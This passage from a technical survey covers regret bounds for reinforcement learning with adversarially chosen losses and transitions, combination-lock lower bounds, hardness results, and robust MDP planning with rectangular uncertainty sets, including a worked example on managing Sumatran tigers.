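| Levy and colleagues | policy optimisation | $H^{7/4}\sqrt{SAT}$ | 1,100,000 |
| Li and Tsuchiya, November | occupancy measures | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 200,000 |
| Zhang (B²OMD) | occupancy measures | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 200,000 |
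| Lower bound | | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 200,000 |

On this reading, the two November algorithms improve on UOB-REPS by a factor of ten. But leading terms are the whole story only when $T$ is large enough, and here that condition is severe. The bound of Li and Tsuchiya has a second term that does not grow with $T$:

$$H^2S^3A^2\max\{SA,H^2\}=10^2\cdot 10^6\cdot 16\cdot 400=6.4\times10^{11}.$$

This is 64,000 times the largest loss that any learner could suffer in a million episodes, so at that length the theorem promises nothing.

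The term is so large because the algorithm disregards whatever happens in an episode after a transition it has not yet estimated, which can add as much as $H$ to its loss each time. There are up to $S^2A=40{,}000$ possible transitions, and with the constants in the paper, the algorithm estimates each one only after seeing it more than $4\times10^{11}$ times. In a run of a million episodes, it would never estimate any of them, so it would learn nothing about what happens after the first step. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, and a tuned version might do much better in practice, but no theorem covers that version.

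The other recent bounds differ a lot in this respect. Zhang's extra term is $S^5A$. Levy and colleagues give an extra term of $H^4S^2A$ for Kulkarni and colleagues' algorithm and none for their own. The last column below shows roughly how many episodes it takes for each bound to drop below the trivial $HT$.

| Algorithm | Leading term at $T=10^6$ | Extra term | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
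| Li and Tsuchiya, November | 200,000 | $6.4\times10^{11}$ | $6.4\times10^{10}$ |
| Zhang | 200,000 | $4\times10^{10}$ | $4\times10^{9}$ |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 6,300,000 | $4\times10^{8}$ | $4.4\times10^{7}$ |
| Levy and colleagues | 1,100,000 | none | 13,000 |

Even after it becomes non-trivial, Li and Tsuchiya's bound stays above the $HS\sqrt{AT}$ of UOB-REPS until about $10^{17}$ episodes. The UOB-REPS figure is also only a leading term, so this comparison needs some care. The proof of Jin and colleagues drops lower-order terms, and Levy and colleagues list an extra $S^3A$, which is 4,000,000 here, for the October algorithm with the same rate. For a problem of this size and a million episodes, the bound of Levy and colleagues is the most informative of those with the right dependence on $S$, although its rate is not optimal. The minimax rate is settled in the limit of many episodes,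 but how small the regret can be over a realistic number of episodes is still open.

### Other benchmarks and easier losses

The best fixed policy may do badly if the losses drift. Dynamic regret therefore compares the learner with a sequence of policies. If the sequence can change in every episode, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. In the guessing game with random losses, this benchmark has zero loss, while every learner has an expected loss of $T/2$. Sublinear regret is possible if the benchmark changes rarely. With a known kernel and $m$ stretches of constant policy, a learner that knew when each stretch began could restart O-REPS each time and have total regret of at most about $\sqrt{m\,HSAT}$. In the running example, this bound is 200,000 for ten stretches, compared with 63,000 for one. Every upper bound above also applies to minimax-value regret, because it is never larger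 than hindsight regret.

An adversarial guarantee can also be weaker than necessary. If the losses come from a fixed distribution, a learner can often achieve regret that grows only like a power of $\log T$. "Best-of-both-worlds" algorithms achieve this when the losses are random and a $\sqrt T$ rate when the losses are adversarial, with no advance information about which case applies. Jin, Huang and Luo (2021) gave such guarantees for an unknown kernel using occupancy measures, and Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023) did so with policy optimisation. According to Li and Tsuchiya, the worst-case rates of the policy-optimisation versions are still those of Luo and colleagues, $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ and $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$. Li and Tsuchiya leave open whether one algorithm can combine logarithmic regret on random losses with $H\sqrt{SAT}$ on adversarial ones.

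## Transitions chosen by an adversary

The algorithms in the previous section depend on having the same kernel in every episode. If nature also picks a new kernel $P_t$ for each episode, the polytope of occupancy measures changes, and even the benchmark policy visits states with different frequencies from episode to episode.

Working with the average kernel doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in odd-numbered episodes the first move leads to state $x$, and $x$ leads to a good state with loss 0, while $y$ would have led to a bad state with loss 1. In even-numbered episodes, $x$ and $y$ swap roles. The learner always ends up in the good state. But the average kernel leads to $x$ and $y$ with probability ½ each, and from either one to the bad state with probability ½, so the expected loss under it is ½. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement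 Learning* that such errors recur in every episode and can add up to linear regret.

The benchmark also needs a more careful definition. In an example from the same paper, nature alternates between two kernels. The state at the second step reveals which kernel is in force, but the state at the third step doesn't. The best Markov policy has an average loss of 0.4 over five episodes, while a policy that remembers the second state has zero loss. Hindsight regret can therefore be defined against the best Markov policy or, more strictly, against the best history-dependent policy.

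### The combination lock

Tian and colleagues proved that even the Markov version is impossible for a learner that sees only its own path, however much computing power it has. Their proof uses a "combination lock". Slightly simplified, it works as follows.

Each step has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. Nature fixes a hidden string of bits $X=(x_1,\dots,x_H)$ for all episodes and draws a fresh random string $Y=(y_1,\dots,y_H)$ for each episode. The learner starts in state 0, on the right track. If it is on the right track in state $w$ at step $h$, the correct action is $x_h\oplus w$, which means $x_h$ when $w=0$ and the opposite bit when $w=1$. The correct action leads to state $y_h$, still on the right track. The other action leads to state $1-y_h$ and puts the learner on the wrong track, where both actions at every later step $k$ lead to state $1-y_k$. The loss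 is 0 until the end, when it is 1 with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ on the right track and $\tfrac12$ on the wrong one, and otherwise 0.

If $H=3$, $X=101$ and $Y=011$, the correct actions are 1, 0 and 0, and a learner that plays them passes through states 0, 1 and 1. A learner that plays 0 at the first step passes through states 1, 0 and 0, whatever it does afterwards. Since $Y$ is random, these two sequences are equally likely, so the learner cannot tell from the states which track it is on. Whatever the learner does, each next state is 0 or 1 with probability ½.

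If $Y$ stayed fixed, the learner could map the whole kernel in at most $4H$ episodes, or 80 for $H=20$, because there are at most four transitions to try at each step. With a new $Y$ each episode, the only information comes from the final loss, which depends on whether the learner got every bit of $X$ right. Yet the policy "play $x_h\oplus w$" stays on the right track in every episode, and because it is a fixed Markov policy, hindsight regret compares the learner with it.

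The problem is thus as hard as a bandit problem with $2^H$ arms, one for each possible $X$, where one arm has a slightly lower expected loss than the others. To prove this, Tian and colleagues turn any algorithm for the lock into an algorithm for the bandit:

1. Draw a random string $Y$ and show its bits to the lock algorithm, one at a time, as the states it visits.
2. Record the algorithm's actions and combine each with the state in which the algorithm took it, using $\oplus$. The result is the string that the algorithm was in effect guessing.
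3. Pull the arm with that label, and give the resulting loss to the algorithm as its final loss.

The lock algorithm sees exactly the same distribution of states and losses as it would in the real lock, so the two regrets are equal. Now let $M=2^H$. Detecting a difference of $\varepsilon$ in an arm's expected loss takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls, so finding the best of $M$ arms takes about $M/\varepsilon^2$. If nature sets $\varepsilon$ to a small multiple of $\sqrt{M/T}$, then $T$ episodes are too few, and the learner loses about $\varepsilon$ in most of them, for a total of order $\varepsilon T=\sqrt{MT}$. Since $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed a constant, the regret for $T<M$ is of order $T$. Up to a constant factor, the lower bound is

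$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H\,T},\;T\big\}.$$

For $H=20$, $2^H$ is 1,048,576, so the learner needs about a million episodes before its regret can be sublinear. Reducing the average excess loss to 0.01 would take about ten billion episodes. For $H=50$, the learner needs about $10^{15}$ episodes before its regret can be sublinear.

The lower bound also applies to games against an opponent whose moves the learner can't see. The opponent can imitate the lock with four actions per state, one for each way of assigning the two next states to the learner's two actions.

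### Which feedback removes the exponential

Schlisselberg and colleagues extended the lock to $A$ actions and $n=S/H$ states at each step, and found a matching upper bound for the Markov benchmark. Their algorithm keeps a weight for every deterministic Markov policy. Each episode gives information about every policy that would have taken the same actions along the observed path, so the regret depends on the number of action sequences, $A^H$, rather than the much larger number of policies.

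They also worked out the rates when the learner sees more. The table lists these, with values for the previous section's example ($H=10$, $S=100$, $A=4$, so $n=10$). As before, the values leave out constants.

| Losses seen | Kernel seen after the episode? | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | yes | $H\sqrt{ST\ln A}$ | 118,000 at $T=10^6$ |
| on the path | yes | between $H\sqrt{SAT}$ and $S\sqrt{HAT\ln A}$ | 200,000 to 745,000 at $T=10^6$ |
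| all | no | at least $\sqrt{nA^{H-1}T}$ | linear up to about 2.6 million episodes |
| on the path | no | $\sqrt{nA^HT}$, up to factors of $H$ and logarithms | linear up to about 10 million episodes |

So the exponential comes from hidden kernels, and it remains even when the learner sees all the losses. In the lock, a learner that saw the kernel after one episode could read off $X$ at once, because at every step the two actions lead to different places only from the right-track state, and the correct action is the one that stays on the right track.

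Regret against the best history-dependent policy is much higher. Wang and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of order $\sqrt{(nA)^H\,T}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner sees only its own path. A history-dependent benchmark can make a separate choice after every possible history, and the number of histories grows with the number of states at each step as well as the number of actions. In the example, $(nA)^H$ is about $10^{16}$, compared with $10^7$ for $nA^H$. Their algorithm, AD-FTRL, runs follow-the-regularised-leader over whole trajectories. It divides the loss of each observed trajectory by the product of the probabilities with which it chose its actions. It knows these probabilities, so it doesn't need to estimate a kernel. The theorem shows that sublinear regret is possible, but a learner would rarely have enough episodes to benefit from it.

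### Hard to compute even with full information

In the first row of the table, the regret is polynomial in every parameter, but computation is an obstacle. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) considers a learner that must cross a layered graph in each episode and afterwards sees the weights on all its edges. An adversary chooses both the graph and the weights. The paper proves that a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret is of order $T^{1-\delta}$ times a polynomial in the size of the graph, for some $\delta>0$, would also solve agnostic parity learning.

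In that problem, the learner sees a string of bits in each round and predicts a label. It has to do nearly as well as the best rule that predicts the parity of the bits in a fixed set of positions, even if no such rule fits all the labels. The reduction uses a graph with a layer for each bit and two nodes per layer, which record whether the parity so far is even or odd. Each action either counts the bit or skips it, and counting a 1 switches the parity. The last edge has loss 1 if the final parity disagrees with the label. Every parity rule then corresponds to a fixed policy whose total loss is the rule's number of mistakes, so low regret against policies implies low regret against parity rules. The best known algorithm for learning noisy parities on $n$ bits takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, and cryptographers have built protocols on the assumption that the problem is hard.

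Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, derived a similar result from the more standard assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems in polynomial time. Their result holds even if the learner knows the game, the opponent picks from a known list of about $H$ Markov policies, and the opponent reveals its choice after each episode.

These results concern running time and allow slow algorithms to succeed. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give one for a single process that never resets, where the learner sees the kernel and the loss function after every step. It keeps a weight for each policy in a comparison class $\Pi$ and has expected regret of at most

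$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\ln|\Pi|}+\ln|\Pi|,$$

where $T$ counts steps, not episodes. The number $\tau$ comes from a mixing assumption: under every policy and every kernel that nature may choose, the difference between any two distributions over states shrinks by a factor of at least $e^{-1/\tau}$ per step. The algorithm rarely changes its policy, because after each change the state takes a while to behave as if the new policy had been in use all along.

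With 1,000 policies, $\tau=5$ and a million steps, the bound is about 142,000, or 0.14 per step. The algorithm is feasible at this size if the learner can compute each policy's expected loss. Competing with all deterministic policies would only change the factor $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|}$ in the bound to $\sqrt{S\ln A}$, but the algorithm would need $A^S$ weights.

The hardness proof depends on nature controlling both the graphs and the weights. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that if the weights come from a fixed distribution, an efficient algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$ even against the best path in each episode. If nature controls both but has only a few graphs to choose from, another efficient algorithm has regret proportional to the number of graphs.

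### Limiting how much the kernel changes

One way to weaken nature is to let it change the kernel anywhere, but charge the regret for the total change. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure the corruption of the kernels by

$$C=\min_{P'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\big\|P_t(\cdot\mid s,a)-P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

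where the maximum is over the states at step $h$. It is 0 for a fixed kernel and at most $2HT$. With arbitrary losses and bandit feedback, their regret is of order $\sqrt T+C$, leaving out factors that depend on $H$, $S$ and $A$. Suppose nature redirects one transition completely in 1% of a million episodes. Then $C$ is at most 20,000, and the bound is still useful. If nature instead alternates between two destinations, every candidate $P'$ is at an average distance of at least 1 from the kernels it must match, so $C$ is at least $T$ and the bound is vacuous.

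The algorithm is a modified UOB-REPS that widens the confidence set for a state-action pair with $N$ visits by a term of order $C/N$. This alone isn't enough, because when nature changes the kernel, the true visiting probability can exceed the upper occupancy bound, and the estimates can be much too high at states that the best policy visits often. Subtracting a bonus proportional to each episode's corruption would correct this, but the learner doesn't know how much corruption each episode contained. The algorithm therefore subtracts large bonuses the first several times that a state's occupancy bound falls within a given range, until they add up to enough to cover all of $C$. A further construction removes the need to know $C$ in advance but adds logarithmic factors to the regret bound.

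### Limiting where the kernel changes

A network may be reliable except for one router. Schlisselberg and colleagues model such cases by letting nature choose the transitions freely at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of the episode. The kernel at the other steps is fixed but unknown. Nature still chooses all the losses.

Their main idea restores the fixed polytope. A condition $c$ records what happened at the adversarial steps so far, meaning the state, the action and the next state at each. The occupancy measure then splits into two factors:

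$$q_t(s,a)=\sum_c\mu(s,a,c)\,\rho_t(c).$$

Here $\rho_t(c)$ is the probability that nature's transitions in episode $t$ produce the outcomes in $c$, given the states and actions in $c$. The other factor, $\mu$, depends only on the policy and the fixed part of the kernel. Suppose a policy sends a packet through a congested node with probability 0.2 if the router forwards it to $u$ and 0.7 if the router forwards it to $v$. Nature can move the overall probability anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, but it can't change either of those two numbers. The expected loss is linear in $\mu$, with $\rho_t(c)\,\ell_t(s,a)$ taking the place of the loss. Changes in the kernel therefore become changes in the loss, which mirror descent can handle.

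If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, the regret against the best Markov policy is of order

$$H\sqrt{n^3A^{\Lambda+1}T}+HS\sqrt{AT},$$

plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The exponent is now $\Lambda+1$ instead of $H$. In the running example at a million episodes, the bound stays below the trivial 10,000,000 for up to three adversarial steps. Against history-dependent policies the leading term is $H\sqrt{n^{\Lambda+2}A^{\Lambda+1}T}$, and the bound is non-trivial for only one adversarial step. The algorithm for the history-dependent benchmark runs in time polynomial in $n^\Lambda$ and $A^\Lambda$, but the one for the Markov benchmark is inefficient.

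If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, it can run a copy of the algorithm for every possible set of $\Lambda$ steps and learn which copy does best. This adds a term of order $T^{2/3}$, which Schlisselberg and colleagues suspect is larger than necessary.

Neither limit on nature implies the other. A router that alternates between two destinations makes the corruption bound linear, but it counts as only one adversarial step. A kernel that drifts slightly at every step may have little corruption, but it has $\Lambda=H-1$, which is the exponential case.

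### Limiting or revealing the opponent's policy

In a game, an opponent's actions change the transition kernel, and the learner may be able to observe them. Liu, Wang and Jin show that observing these actions doesn't guarantee low regret. An opponent that plays one fixed history-dependent policy can force regret of order $\min\{T,2^H\}$ against the best Markov policy, and one that picks at random from $H$ unknown Markov policies can force $\min\{T,2^H\}/H$. These bounds hold because such opponents can simulate an environment with a hidden state, and some environments of this kind take exponentially many episodes to learn. The opponent's actions are no more informative than observations in the simulated environment.

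Liu and colleagues consider an opponent that reveals its whole policy after each episode, including what it would have done in states that never came up. This is like seeing the kernel in the table above, except that the learner still has to learn how each pair of actions affects the game. They obtain regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$ against the best Markov policy, where $A$ is the number of action pairs, whatever policies the opponent uses. Against the best history-dependent policy, they need the opponent to use a limited number $N$ of different policies, and the regret has additional terms, including one of order $HN\sqrt T$.

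Without a limit on $N$, the learner again cannot guarantee low regret against the history-dependent benchmark, and their example raises doubts about the benchmark itself. The game has one state, and the learner wins if its last action matches the opponent's last action. The opponent chooses all its actions by fair coin flips at the start of each episode, so no learner can win more than half the time on average. But with fewer than about $2^H$ episodes, most sequences of earlier actions occur only once, so some history-dependent policy matches nearly every last action just by encoding the record of play. The learner's regret is therefore linear, even though the coin flips contain no pattern it could have learned.

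### Changing the benchmark

The remaining option does not restrict nature and measures regret against the minimax value $v^*$. In the lock, suppose nature may choose both $X$ and $Y$ afresh in each episode. If it chooses at random, every policy guesses $X$ with probability $2^{-H}$, so no policy can guarantee an expected loss below $\tfrac12-\varepsilon/2^H$. A learner that guesses at random has exactly this expected loss, whatever nature does. Its minimax-value regret is zero, while its hindsight regret against a fixed $X$ is almost $\varepsilon T$.

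Tian and colleagues showed that a learner can achieve sublinear regret against the minimax value even when it never sees the opponent's actions. However, a learner can meet this benchmark without exploiting a weak opponent, as the coin-tosser does in the guessing game.

The benchmark can also be too easy to meet. If nature can send the learner to the worst state from anywhere, $v^*$ is the loss of being stuck there, and every policy meets it. A more demanding benchmark requires limiting nature's choices, for example to a set of kernels that excludes the most extreme ones.

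## Robust decision processes with independent uncertainty at each state and action

A robust MDP limits nature to a given set of kernels, the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$. The learner knows $\mathcal U$ and the losses before it acts, so it has nothing to estimate. Its only problem is planning, which means finding a policy whose expected loss is as small as possible under the worst kernel in the set:

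$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Planners usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and a policy that is best for the estimates can do badly if the true probabilities are slightly different. Satia and Lave addressed this problem in 1973 by putting an upper and a lower bound on each probability, as Ou and Bi (2024) recount in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently developed the theory of robust decision processes in its present form. They published full versions in journals in 2005, Iyengar under the same title and Nilim and El Ghaoui as *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

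### Products of local sets

Let $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ be the set of distributions that nature may use for the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the product of these local sets,

$$\mathcal U=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal U_{s,a},$$

so that every combination of local choices is a permitted kernel. The simplest case is an ordinary rectangle, which is a product of two intervals. If one unknown quantity affects several actions or states, its effects are linked and the set is not (s,a)-rectangular.

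The fork in the first section is an example. It has two kernels, and under each of them only one action leads to the bad state. The smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing both has four kernels, including one under which both actions lead to the bad state. Nature can pick that kernel before play and keep it, so the learner loses 1 at every fork. With the original two kernels, nature could force this loss only by choosing between them at each fork after seeing the learner's action.

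### The robust Bellman operator

The robust version of the Bellman recursion adds a maximum over the local set:

$$(\mathcal TV)(s)=\min_a\Big[\ell(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The maximum is called nature's inner problem. Randomising over actions does not help the learner, because nature can choose its worst response to each action independently of its responses to the others. The worst-case loss of a mixture is therefore the average of its actions' worst-case losses, weighted by their probabilities, so the best single action does at least as well.

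The operator $\mathcal T$ is a contraction. Suppose $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. Then for any distribution $p$, the average of $V$ exceeds the average of $W$ by at most $d$. The same holds for the largest averages over $\mathcal U_{s,a}$, and discounting reduces the bound to $\gamma d$. Adding the loss and minimising over actions cannot increase this difference, so $\mathcal TV\le\mathcal TW+\gamma d$. Swapping $V$ and $W$ gives the reverse bound. Applying $\mathcal T$ repeatedly therefore converges to its unique fixed point $V^*$.

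We still need to show that $V^*$ is the value of the planning problem. Let $\pi^*(s)$ be an action that attains the minimum in state $s$, and let $p^*_{s,a}$ be a distribution that attains the maximum for each state and action. Such a distribution exists if the local sets are closed.

A learner that follows $\pi^*$ from state $s$ loses at most $V^*(s)$. By the fixed-point equation, its loss in the current step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V^*$ at the next state is at most $V^*(s)$, whichever member of the local set nature uses. Applying this inequality at every step bounds the total loss. The argument does not require nature to repeat its choices, so the bound holds even if nature picks a new distribution at every visit, after seeing the whole history and the latest action.

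Nature can keep the learner's expected loss at or above $V^*(s)$ with a single kernel. The distributions $p^*_{s,a}$ together form a kernel $P^*$, which belongs to $\mathcal U$ because $\mathcal U$ is a product. If nature always uses $P^*$, the fixed-point equation is the ordinary Bellman equation of an MDP with that kernel. So no policy has an expected loss below $V^*(s)$, even if it depends on the history or was designed with full knowledge of $P^*$.

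So the stationary deterministic policy $\pi^*$ is optimal, and nature gains nothing by varying its choice over time. The proof doesn't need the local sets to be convex. The contraction holds without rectangularity, as Grand-Clément notes, but assembling $P^*$ requires it. Without rectangularity, $V^*$ is still an upper bound on the loss of $\pi^*$, but nature may be unable to make all its worst choices at once.

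Over an infinite discounted run, the worst-case value is the same whether nature fixes the kernel once or chooses again at every step. This is useful in practice because, as Nilim and El Ghaoui point out, confidence sets are easier to derive from data under the first assumption, while the recursion is easiest to justify under the second. One can therefore use the first to build the sets and the second to compute the value. Over a finite run the two values can differ, because the distribution that is worst with one step left may not be worst with ten steps left. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that the gap shrinks by a factor of about $\gamma$ with each additional step.

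Iyengar proves a related result, that the worst-case loss of any stationary policy is the same whether nature keeps one kernel or varies it. Once the policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the members of the local sets, and such an MDP always has a stationary optimal policy. Iyengar also remarks that a stationary policy is not optimal for the learner if nature must keep one kernel. For the worst-case value, this conflicts with the argument above, since $P^*$ is itself a fixed kernel. Adapting can still lower the learner's loss when the true kernel is milder than $P^*$.

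### Whether to protect the tigers

Each year, a conservation group decides whether to manage a population of Sumatran tigers by preventing poaching or to do nothing. With management, the population goes extinct with probability 0.06 per year. Without it, the risk depends on how well the subpopulations are connected, which is hard to measure and changes with the supply of prey. The group estimates a risk of 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%. The local set for managing is therefore a single distribution, and the local set for doing nothing contains a distribution for each extinction probability $p$ from 0.08 to 0.2.

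Suppose that each year after extinction costs 1, that each year of management costs 0.35, and that $\gamma=0.9$. Extinction is permanent, so the loss from then on is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. If the group manages for as long as the tigers survive, its expected loss $V$ satisfies

$$V=0.35+0.9\,(0.06\cdot 10+0.94\,V),$$

which gives $V\approx5.78$. If it never manages, $V=0.9\,(10p+(1-p)V)$, or $V=9p/(0.1+0.9p)$.

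| Plan | $p=0.08$ | $p=0.14$ (midpoint) | $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage every year | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Do nothing | 4.19 | 5.58 | 6.43 |

A planner that uses the midpoint does nothing, but the robust planner manages because nature would choose $p=0.2$ every year. By the fixed-point equation, doing nothing for one year and managing from then on has a worst-case loss of $0.9\,(0.2\cdot10+0.8\cdot5.78)\approx5.96$, which is more than the 5.78 from managing every year. The robust planner would also do nothing if the upper end of the interval were below about 0.152, regardless of the lower end.

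The robust choice also depends on the time horizon. Management lowers the worst-case risk of extinction by 0.14, so it is worth its cost when $0.9\cdot0.14$ times the gap between the two states' remaining losses exceeds 0.35, which requires a gap above 2.78. Applying the operator repeatedly from $V=0$ gives the robust plan for one remaining year, then two, and so on. With five or fewer years left, the gap is too small and the group should do nothing. With six or more it should manage, and over an infinite horizon the gap is 4.22.

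The values take longer to settle than the decision. Each application of $\mathcal T$ multiplies the error by at most $0.9$, and the initial error is 10, so 66 applications guarantee an error below 0.01. Grand-Clément gives a bound for a policy that is optimal for values with error $\varepsilon$: it is within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum, which is 0.18 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

### Shapes of local sets

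With only two possible next states, every closed convex local set is an interval. With more, the shape of the set affects how cautious the plan is and how hard it is to find the worst-case distribution in the set.

Suppose that in 100 trials an action led to three states 60, 30 and 10 times, and the remaining losses from those states are 2, 4 and 10. The observed frequencies $\hat p=(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ give an expected remaining loss of 3.4. Nature will move probability towards the third state as far as the local set allows.

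**Intervals.** The set gives each next state a lower and an upper bound on its probability, as in the confidence sets of UOB-REPS. Nature starts with every probability at its lower bound and distributes the rest from the highest remaining loss to the lowest, raising each state's probability to its upper bound before moving to the next. With bounds of $\hat p\pm0.1$, it starts from $(0.5,0.2,0)$ and has 0.3 to distribute. It gives 0.2 to the third state and 0.1 to the second, and the expected loss is 4.2. After sorting the states, this takes a single pass.

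**L1 balls.** The set contains every distribution whose absolute differences from $\hat p$ sum to at most $\theta$. Nature takes $\theta/2$ of probability from the states with the lowest losses and gives it to the state with the highest, which again requires only sorting. Ou and Bi give a radius that works for all states and actions at once. With $N$ trials of each pair, the product of the balls contains the true kernel with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

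$$\theta=\sqrt{\frac2N\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

For 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, a radius of 0.1 requires about 15,700 trials of each state-action pair. Most of these trials are due to the factor $2^S$, so far fewer are needed if each action can lead to only a few states.

**KL balls.** These sets limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, $D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\big(p(s')/\hat p(s')\big)$, to at most some $t$. Convex duality turns nature's problem over a whole distribution into a problem with one variable:

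$$\max_{D(p\|\hat p)\le t}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\ln\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{V(s')/\lambda}+t\lambda\Big\}.$$

The worst distribution is proportional to $\hat p(s')\,e^{V(s')/\lambda}$, so it shifts probability smoothly from the observed frequencies towards next states with higher losses. Bisection finds $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Iyengar's bound gives about 19 halvings, up to a constant factor, for computing the expected loss in the example to within 0.001. Each halving requires one pass over the next states. To choose $t$, Iyengar uses the fact that for large $N$, $2N$ times the divergence between the true distribution and the observed frequencies approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. For three next states and 95% confidence, this gives $t=5.99/(2N)$, or 0.03 after 100 trials.

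The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters when some outcome has never occurred. If the tigers have survived 20 unmanaged years, the observed extinction frequency is 0. Any distribution with a positive extinction probability then has infinite divergence $D(p\,\|\,\hat p)$, so the KL ball excludes extinction. Nilim and El Ghaoui also propose a likelihood set, which limits $D(\hat p\,\|\,p)$ instead. With the corresponding 95% cutoff, it allows extinction probabilities of up to about 0.09, and bisection is just as fast. Wasserstein balls, which limit how much probability moves between states, weighted by distance, can also include outcomes that never occurred.

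**Polytopes.** A planner may also know facts such as "the second state is at least as likely as the third". A finite list of such linear inequalities defines a polytope, and nature's inner problem becomes a linear program. Intervals and L1 balls are special cases with faster methods. If the set is a list of $K$ candidate distributions, checking each one solves the inner problem and multiplies planning time by $K$.

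Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that polytopes, and intervals in particular, represent statistical uncertainty poorly and can lead to very conservative policies. How much this matters depends on the number of next states. The table shows the worst-case expected loss for 95% confidence sets in two cases. One is the example above. In the other, each of 100 next states has occurred in 1% of 10,000 trials, and the remaining loss is 0 from half of these states and 10 from the other half.

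| Local set | 3 next states, 100 trials | 100 next states, 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies only | 3.40 | 5.00 |
| Intervals | 4.07 | 6.73 |
| L1 ball | 4.67 | 5.60 |
| KL ball | 4.03 | 5.55 |

With three next states, intervals do almost as well as the KL ball. With 100, they raise the expected loss three times as much as the KL ball does. This is because intervals let nature push all 50 bad states to their upper limits together, which is extremely unlikely by chance. The L1 ball looks worst in the small example partly because its radius comes from a bound valid for any number of trials, while the intervals and the KL ball here rely on large-sample approximations.

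### The complexity of exact planning

With intervals, L1 balls and KL balls, robust planning to a given accuracy takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning, though general polytopes can add a lot. Nilim and El Ghaoui calculate that with KL or likelihood sets, the extra factor is logarithmic in the accuracy. But the number of times one must apply the operator grows roughly as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so these results don't show that planning is easy when $\gamma$ is very close to 1, or when one needs an exact answer.

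The exact problem is to decide whether some policy has a worst-case loss of at most a given number. For an ordinary MDP, a linear program solves this in polynomial time. Iyengar observed that the constraints in the robust version of that program are no longer convex. They require $V(s)$ to be at most $\ell(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times nature's maximum, and a maximum of linear functions on the larger side of an inequality can make the feasible region nonconvex.

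The difficulty of the problem can also depend on how the planner describes a polytope. A set in which each of 100 next states has a probability between 0 and 0.02 can be described by 200 inequalities and the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. The same set has about $10^{29}$ corners, one for each way to give probability 0.02 to exactly 50 of the states. Earlier work showed that the problem is in both NP and coNP when polytopes are given as lists of corners. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) studied polytopes given by inequalities, the form that planners typically use.

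They prove that a computer can find the worst-case loss of a given stationary deterministic policy in polynomial time. For a fixed policy, $V(s)$ must be at least $\ell(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')$ for every $p$ in the local set. Linear-programming duality replaces these infinitely many linear constraints with a small number of constraints and a few extra variables. The planning problem is therefore in NP, because one can check in polynomial time whether a proposed policy is good enough.

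The kernel $P^*$ can be used in a similar way to check a "no" answer. If every policy has a worst-case loss above the given number, then there is a single kernel, made of corners of the local sets, under which every policy's loss is above that number, and a linear program can verify this. The problem is therefore in coNP as well, so it can be NP-hard only if NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

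A polynomial-time algorithm for robust planning would nevertheless be a major result. If a local set contains every distribution over certain states, nature can choose any of those states as the next one, and the robust MDP becomes a two-player game on a graph. Suilen and Pérez use this to show that robust planning is at least as hard as solving parity games, in which two players move a token around a graph forever and the winner depends on whether the highest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

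For a fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration runs in polynomial time. It computes the worst-case loss of the current policy, switches each state to the action that is best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. The proven limit on the number of rounds is about $S^2A/(1-\gamma)$ times a logarithm, which comes to several million for 100 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.9$. Far fewer rounds can be enough in practice. Suilen and Pérez tested the method on robust MDPs used to measure how differently two states of an ordinary MDP behave. With 10,000 states, it took 7 or 8 rounds and about 390 seconds, compared with 143 rounds and 5,300 seconds for a version of value iteration. With 160,000 states, neither method finished, because policy iteration ran out of memory on its first large linear program and value iteration, which solves many small ones, reached the two-hour time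 limit.

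## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses: credal sets over environments

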